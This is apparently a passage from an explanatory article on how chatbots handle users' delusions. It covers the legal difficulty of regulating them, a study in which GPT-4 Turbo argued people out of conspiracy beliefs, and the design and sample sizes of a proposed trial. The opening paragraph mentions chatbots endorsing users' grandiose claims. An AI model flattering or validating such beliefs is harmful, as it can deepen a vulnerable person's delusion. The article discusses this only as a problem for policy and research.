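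Suicide is easier to legislate for than delusions because the danger is clear and companies can give users a crisis line number. A duty to act on delusions would require lawmakers to define a delusion in terms a company could apply to a chat. If the duty covered users' messages, lawmakers would also have to decide whether companies may infer mental illness without consent, which privacy laws in Europe and Washington State restrict. A duty to stop chatbots from endorsing grandiose claims would raise fewer of these problems.

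### Evidence from real users

None of these tests measured what happened to a real person after an alarm. The nearest trial with real people is a 2024 study in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which about 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with specific evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The study shows that a chatbot can change firmly held beliefs. But the participants had volunteered for a study and were not in the middle of a psychotic episode, and delusions resist evidence far more than ordinary beliefs do.

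A chatbot company could run the missing trial. It would randomly assign flagged users to one of two reasonable responses, such as a grounding reply or the chatbot's normal safety instructions, so that nobody lost existing protection. A month later, it would ask volunteers from both groups how strongly they still held the belief, how they were sleeping and whether they had talked to anyone about it. Their answers would not depend on the score that triggered the alarm.

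False alarms would make the trial larger, because most of the people in it would have no delusion to recover from. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the average rate of the outcome and *d* is the difference between the groups. Suppose that half the people in a spiral would still hold the belief after a month, and that the better response reduces this to 40%. The table uses three of the precision levels from the earlier examples of false alarms, rounding the best one up to 100%.

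| Share of flags that are right | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 400 |
| 14% | about 4,800 |
| 1.3% | about 55,000 |

Even the largest of these trials is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Recruitment would be harder than the number of users might lead one to expect, since the people with the strongest beliefs may be the least willing to answer a survey from the company that questioned those beliefs. An independent research team could run the survey instead and, with permission, also ask a relative.
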